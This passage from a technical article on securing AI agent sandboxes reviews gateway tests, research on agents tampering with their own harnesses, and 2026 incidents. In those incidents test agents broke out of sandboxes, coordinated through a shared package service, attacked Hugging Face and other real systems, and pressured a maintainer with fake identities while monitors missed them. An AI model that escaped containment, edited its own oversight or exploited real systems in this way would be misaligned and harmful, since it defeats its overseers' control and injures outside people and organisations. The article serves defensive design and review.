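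Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times. A model failed a scenario if it attempted the dangerous action even once. The models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them. With the gateway in place, no dangerous action got through. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because the gateway's rules denied the test user those tools.

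In a banking test, the gateway blocked all seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. The two models' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded without the gateway either, so in this test it made the agents less useful without preventing a successful attack.

Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, counting only the gateway's own work. Rivet estimates that reaching the other machine takes about 10 milliseconds per call, over 300 times as long.

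The gateway also issues a receipt for each message it accepts, as a QR code that people can forward or screenshot. Across eight conditions, including compression and cropping, an average of 94% of receipts passed verification, and none of 25 forgeries passed. Two of the 25 receipts failed even when nobody had altered the image. A receipt identifies the user and the message but not the tool calls that followed, so an investigator still needs the log.

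The gateway controls only the calls that reach it. Kodathala tried it with two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools, and the model used those tools without ever calling the gateway. He recommends disabling those tools, making the gateway the agent's only network route, and storing credentials in the gateway so that other tools can't use them.

The gateway holds the same secret keys as the users, so it could forge a user's signature. Its records can therefore serve as proof to the company that runs it, but not to an outsider who distrusts that company. The design also doesn't help much when an attacker uses prompt injection to request something the current user is allowed to do.

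### Isolation also hides the agent from its owner

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and files. When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why this software couldn't inspect it. Claude ran in a virtual machine that isolated it from the rest of the computer, and this isolation also prevented the security software from seeing inside.

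Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs afterwards. It acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring, and advises other builders to plan early for discussing it with security teams. If an administrator exports the logs once an hour and an agent starts deleting files just after an export, nobody could learn of it from the logs for almost an hour. The logs may also omit what a package did inside the virtual machine without going through the agent's own software.

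The company could install its security software inside the virtual machine, but then the agent's code might be able to disable it. A container would let the company observe more from the host, but its boundary is weaker. A builder can avoid some of this trade-off by sending events from the harness and the proxy to the company's security team as they happen. These events cover the agent's requests and network traffic, but not everything that happens inside the sandbox.

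The lost visibility matters more when the agent can do more damage. It is probably acceptable for a temporary sandbox that holds only a copy of a repository. Cowork can change an employee's own documents, so the security teams had a stronger case.

### Should an agent be able to edit its harness?

One reader of the 2024 post suggested letting agents edit their own harnesses. The reader accepted that this would probably make the agents harder to control, but wasn't sure by how much. People could still monitor tool calls, the agent would have no easy access to the weights, and the builder could add guardrails around the editing tools.

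An agent that can edit the whole harness can also edit the monitoring. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that leading coding agents now write parts of their own harness code and settings, and warns that many small changes can gradually widen what an agent is able to do.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined published runs of four systems that improve their own harnesses and one research agent that edits its workspace. An edit counted as tampering if it broke a rule, such as keeping records accurate or staying within permitted access, regardless of the model's intent. The paper found tampering in all five systems, in 18% to 85% of iterations. In one system, 30% of the findings involved record-keeping code. In the two systems with the longest runs, problems from the first ten iterations sometimes survived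 into the final agent.

The exact rates are uncertain because another model did the auditing. In a separate test, the auditor wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. If an iteration contained ten such edits and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.937^10, or about 48%. The harmless edits in the test closely resembled tampering, so ordinary edits probably cause fewer false alarms. The auditor also missed about a quarter of the tampering the researchers had planted. The finding that tampering is common seems more reliable than the percentages.

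Several published designs let the agent change some parts of its harness but not others. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, concludes that a harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that lacks a tool can write one, but the new tool can reach only what the agent could already reach. The evidence for the design's overall protection against malicious tools comes from its construction and from tests, not from a proof.

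In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent can write new operating rules for itself, but a gate outside its control determines which ones become permanent. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its harness but has no access to its core code, credentials or graders. This isolation did not protect against flaws in two of the graders, which agents could exploit for a full iteration before somebody fixed them.

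Permissions can also go out of date, because an agent may change after someone approves it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its current instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change would cancel the credentials until a person or system authorised the new version. This would be safe but tedious for an agent that edits itself every few minutes, so a builder would probably want to require reauthorisation only for changes that affect what the agent can do.

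A practical compromise is to split the harness in two. The agent can edit the part that holds its prompts, tools and working methods, and that part runs inside the sandbox. A small outer program, which the agent can't edit, checks permissions, forwards tool calls and writes the log. An agent that only fixes tests rarely needs to rewrite its harness, so its builder can keep the whole harness out of reach.

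## Checking that the boundary holds: what the 2026 incidents showed

A separate harness or a credential proxy protects nothing if the running system doesn't match the design. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed that agents they were testing had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet and nobody had checked, so its agents didn't need to break through one. The institute had given its agents internet access on purpose.

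All three cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to break into a practice target, usually to retrieve hidden text called a flag. The testers had turned off safeguards that normally block such work, to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with its production harness and instructions. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that fixes tests would behave this way.

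The incidents are also a selected sample, since outsiders know only about cases that somebody found and chose to publish. None of the three organisations ran the same agents behind different architectures, so we can't tell from their reports whether the harness belongs inside or outside the sandbox. A reviewer can still learn from them which layers failed and how long people took to notice.

### Trace every path out

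OpenAI gave each test run its own container and controlled the container's network separately. The runs in this incident had no direct internet access. Agents got software through a package service inside OpenAI's research network. This service, a copy of Artifactory, stood between the containers and the public registries. Many workloads shared one credential for it.

This is a sensible design, similar to what many builders would choose. Its weakness was that the package service could reach the internet, so an agent that gained control of the service could too. The sandbox's network rules allowed the traffic because it went to an approved destination, as also happened when files left Claude Cowork.

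The package service was the first part of the boundary to fail. In May, agents got it to contact outside hosts for them, and in June they used the shared credential and a flaw in the service to gain administrator access to it. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. Agents then found a different, previously unknown flaw and soon regained internet access.

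On 9 July, two agents independently breached the sandbox, gaining full control of the virtual machine that hosted their containers. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the connection, so the agent went through the package service instead. Blocking direct connections gave little protection while another route was open. On 19 July, agents broke out of the package service's container and gained administrator rights over the cluster it ran on.

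| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes the first known file to the package service |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents first reach the internet through the service |
| 26 June | Agents become administrators of the service |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the activity, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | The service fails; staff find the intrusion and rebuild it |
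| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI dates the incident's internet access from 8 July, when the activity that led to Hugging Face began, but the boundary first failed on 26 May.

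Once online, agents found access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used the tokens, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker, they had administrator-level access across several clusters.

**Agents in separate sandboxes can communicate through a shared service.** METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the package service as a message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The design did not connect the sandboxes, but agents in all of them could write to the same service. An agent could therefore start with a working method that another had spent hours finding.

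On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the service's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. A reviewer can test for this kind of sharing by writing a harmless marker from one sandbox and looking for it from another, both before and after restarting them.

A reviewer can find indirect paths by listing every service the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. It helps to assume that the agent fully controls each service. In the repository task, a package mirror has to reach a few public registries, so it should have its own allowlist containing only those.

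The reviewer should also test what each approved service will do. OpenAI let some workloads read web content through a cache with centrally enforced rules. In May, agents used that cache to create a repository on Hugging Face, so the cache was forwarding more than read requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion.

Closing one route to information can leave others open. In its experiment with OpenClaw, AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in a different way. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings. It also reconstructed a history of the institute's research from the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the model service returned in response to one request. The researchers had asked the agent to look, so the experiment doesn't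 measure how often agents explore unprompted. It is still a good reason to repeat the whole test after each repair.

OpenAI initially required every workload in this research environment to use a small virtual machine and blocked all outgoing traffic. It also cut off the package service, then removed it from the environment. In the longer term, it requires high-risk code to run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised workload from changing its own network boundary.

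Two layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.01%. But if both make an exception for the same package service, a flaw in that service can let an agent through both. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, because it is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain reachable. A reviewer who finds two firewalls should compare their exceptions before counting them as two defences.

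### Confirm that the settings match the design

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude broke into real systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The six runs made up three incidents, each affecting a different organisation.

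The prompts described Claude's environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither had checked the connection. In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and Claude took credentials and reached several hundred rows of that company's production data. In another run, Claude published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry removed it.

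A reviewer can find a missing boundary like this one with a simple connection test. OpenAI's system might well have passed that test, since it had no direct connection. To find out whether an existing boundary will break, somebody has to attack it and the services it relies on.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a rate of misbehaviour. The 141,006 were runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have got online, and in many of them it may never have tried. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the number of runs involved in incidents from six to seven.

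Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search was better because a search limited to machines that people believe are online can miss machines that are online without their knowledge.

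**Can the agent check the boundary?** Anthropic first said Claude had attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise, which seemed reasonable given the prompt. Anthropic later decided it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. In their reasoning, the models tended to explain away considerable evidence that they were on the real internet.

To study the malicious package incident, researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made the signs of a real environment clearer. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models are better, but 30% is still far too high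 for a builder to rely on the agent to notice a missing boundary and stop.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers who use pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to:

- block internet access by default, so that the sandbox can reach only the model service
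- keep the keys for that service outside the sandbox
- verify this configuration before every evaluation
- have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision

The escape test should run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. It usefully supplements a settings check because the agent may try routes the designer didn't consider. But a failed attempt shows only that this model didn't find a way out in the time it had. A single ten-minute attempt is weak evidence if a builder plans to run an agent thousands of times, and Anthropic recommends testing at length.

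Anthropic also advises testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The claim "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as fake.

Ordinary configuration mistakes also turn up outside AI companies' cybersecurity tests. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two authorised attempts in 2025 to break into proprietary agent products: an assistant that fixes reported bugs on GitHub and a platform on which users build their own agents.

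In both cases, the testers ran their own code in the container and found it poorly isolated. The GitHub assistant's container could reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories. The agent platform's container had unrestricted outgoing network access and contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data also persisted between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's files.

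Two products are too few to show how common these faults are, and the developers may have fixed them since. But Eykholt and colleagues report that one development team trusted its cloud infrastructure because it already hosted ordinary applications safely, and other companies could easily make the same assumption. Those applications performed a fixed set of functions, while an agent can write and run new code in response to a stranger's text.

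A reviewer can catch many of these faults by starting a sandbox exactly as the product does and inspecting it from inside. For the repository task, the reviewer would list the readable files, environment variables and attached storage, then try to connect to a permitted host and an unlisted one. The proxy's log should show both attempts. If the attempt to reach the unlisted host is missing, the traffic may have bypassed the proxy or something else may have blocked it, and the reviewer needs to find out which.

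**Can the agent finish the task inside the boundary?** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This doesn't prove that impossibility alone caused the behaviour, because hard tasks also take longer and give an agent more time to explore. It is still a good reason to confirm that a task is solvable before giving it to an agent. If the failing test in the repository task needs a database that the sandbox can't reach, the builder should provide a test copy or tell the agent to stop and report the problem.

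### How long did it take anyone to notice?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a working sandbox and chose to allow internet access so that agents could download tools and the tests would reflect what a capable attacker could do. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

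Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong. Most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, so they weren't all independent failures. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change.

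The agents didn't break out of their virtual machines or attack the institute's systems, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The institute already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these. It also plans to require a specific justification for internet access. A reviewer who finds a single exception to a stricter rule should ask when somebody last reconsidered it.

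| Case | Agents started acting outside the test | Staff noticed | Approximate delay | What led them to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face intrusion | 8 July | 19–20 July | 12 days | An alert about other activity on OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic, earliest incident in the July report | April | 24 July | 3 months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
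| UK AI Security Institute | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days | General security monitoring of outgoing data |

No monitor built to watch the agents in real time raised the alarm in any of these cases. The institute found its problem fastest because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

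OpenAI's monitoring didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The alert on 19 July was about agents' activity on OpenAI's systems. Staff linked that activity to the intrusion a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside those systems.

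In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected that nothing in the company's account of its incidents suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The objection seems fair for the monitoring Anthropic had at the time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the incidents either.

Anthropic has since tested newer monitors on the three incidents from its July report. It reports that live monitors which can block an action catch this behaviour reliably, and that the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three. A separate set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the malicious package because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it ran the tests, so the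 monitors may do worse on a new kind of failure.

A monitor that reads an agent's explanation can make the same mistake as the agent. A network alarm is less prone to this, because if a sandbox is supposed to be offline, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, regardless of the agent's reasoning. Anthropic recommends monitoring the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic together, and giving the monitor the scope of the exercise so it can check them against it.

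Monitoring also has to cover traffic inside the company. The agent products that Eykholt and colleagues tested ran on infrastructure with logging and monitoring, which didn't flag the attack because the traffic came from trusted internal services. In OpenAI's case, too, the first hop out of the sandbox was to an internal package service.

A reviewer can test the alarms by setting one off. For the repository task, the builder could have a script in the sandbox request an unlisted address or use a decoy credential that no legitimate program needs. The test passes only if the alert reaches a person who knows what to do with it. OpenAI is adding similar decoys, along with automated programs that regularly test whether its controls still work. Regular tests matter because a later change can reopen a blocked path without anyone noticing.

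### Rehearse the shutdown

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they compromised Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced this to agents that were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In late May, another team had already noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet.

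More monitoring wouldn't have fixed that decision. OpenAI is now writing rules for who can pause a test and which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. A smaller company can fit such rules on one page. They could, for example, give the person on call standing permission to stop an agent that reaches a host that should be blocked, without first working out why.

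Stopping a test after an alert also takes time. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring sensors, and took control of the server that hosted the package service. If OpenAI had stopped the tests within an hour, it would probably have prevented both.

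The UK AI Security Institute did manage this, terminating all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of its alert. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had a much larger system to search and didn't know at first that the alert came from a test. But a builder can reduce such uncertainty by labelling every sandbox in advance with its task, model and owner. OpenAI is building tools that can halt all the runs of a given task or type of agent at once, and is working on ending tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

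A shutdown has to cover what the agents leave behind as well as the agents themselves. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and six groups of containers that its models had created, and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. They also rebuilt the compromised cluster. Ending only the agents' processes would have left those accounts available to the next agent that found them.

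For the repository task, a rehearsal could start with a harmless alert and a running agent. The builder would measure how long it takes to stop the sandbox, block its network access and cancel its credentials, including any that the proxy holds. Someone should also check the code host for branches or accounts that the agent created. These steps need to preserve the session log and a copy of the sandbox's disk for investigators.

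The rehearsal should come before the decision to restart. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day after it rebuilt the package service and blocked the known flaws, and agents were back on the internet within about a day. A longer supervised escape attempt with the same models on the rebuilt system might have found the remaining flaw before the tests resumed.
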